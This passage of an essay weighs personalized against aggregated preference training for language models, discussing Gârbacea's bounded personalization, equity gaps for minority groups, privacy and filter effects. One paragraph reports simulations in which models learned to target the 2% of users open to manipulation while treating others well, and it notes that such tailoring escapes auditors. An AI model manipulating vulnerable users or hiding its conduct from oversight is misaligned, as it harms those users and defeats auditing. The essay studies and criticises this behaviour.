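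In this example, the specialist serves the wrong people whenever the error rate exceeds the minority's share, so labels that are 98% accurate are not good enough for a 1% group. Small groups need unusually accurate labels, but people have good reasons to withhold many of the labels that matter, such as income, health or immigration status.

### The case for personal preferences

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that developers should stop training for an average user who may not exist. People with minority preferences on several matters, such as formality and level of detail, get a model that suits them badly on each one. Gârbacea argues that personalization can help them without making anyone else worse off, and cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized text.

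This is persuasive for things like tone, length and technical depth, where one person's answer has little effect on anyone else. But the results on Personal-LLM show that the claim that nobody loses is too optimistic, at least for current methods. The LaMP figure is also an average, so it doesn't show that people with unusual preferences gained.

Personalization also can't help when everyone receives the same output. A college that uses an assistant to write its public financial aid page has to publish one version, and a committee needs one shared summary of its meeting. In the two-type case, average utility then returns to 0.5. The developer must still decide how to weigh the groups against each other.

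Some parts of an answer shouldn't vary between groups, even when a model could vary them. A person who prefers to hear that a vaccine is dangerous shouldn't get different facts from everyone else. Gârbacea accepts this and proposes "bounded personalization", in which style, format and level of expertise can vary freely, value-laden topics need safeguards, and factual accuracy and safety must be the same for everyone.

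The boundary is hard to draw in the cases that matter most here. Gârbacea counts emphasis among the things a system may adapt. Leaving out the grant is a matter of emphasis for a well-off student, but a low-income student who gets the same answer misses a fact worth thousands of dollars. For information like this, setting a minimum standard for every student's answers is safer than guessing who needs the information, and the other students only have to read one extra sentence.

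Critics also worry that a system that knows each user in detail could manipulate people more effectively. Gârbacea replies that imposing the majority's preferences on everyone is a form of manipulation too. But personalized manipulation is harder for outsiders to detect, because an auditor may never see what the system tells one vulnerable person, whereas anyone can examine an answer that everybody receives. In Williams and Carroll's simulations, models learned to target the 2% of users who were open to manipulation while treating the rest well.

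Inferring preferences instead of asking for labels doesn't remove the related problem of privacy. As Gârbacea acknowledges, a system can deduce political views, health conditions or financial status from seemingly harmless choices. For example, an assistant that learns which students want to hear about need-based grants also learns, in effect, which ones are poor.

Finally, a system that adapts to what people wanted in the past may keep them from finding out that they want something else. Suppose an assistant has learned that a student always skips answers about financial aid, and then the student's mother loses her job. The assistant will keep leaving out the grant just when it becomes useful. Gârbacea recommends letting users inspect, correct and reset what a system has learned about them, and showing them some things outside their usual preferences. The second measure matters more here,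 because a student who has never heard of the grant wouldn't know there was anything to correct.
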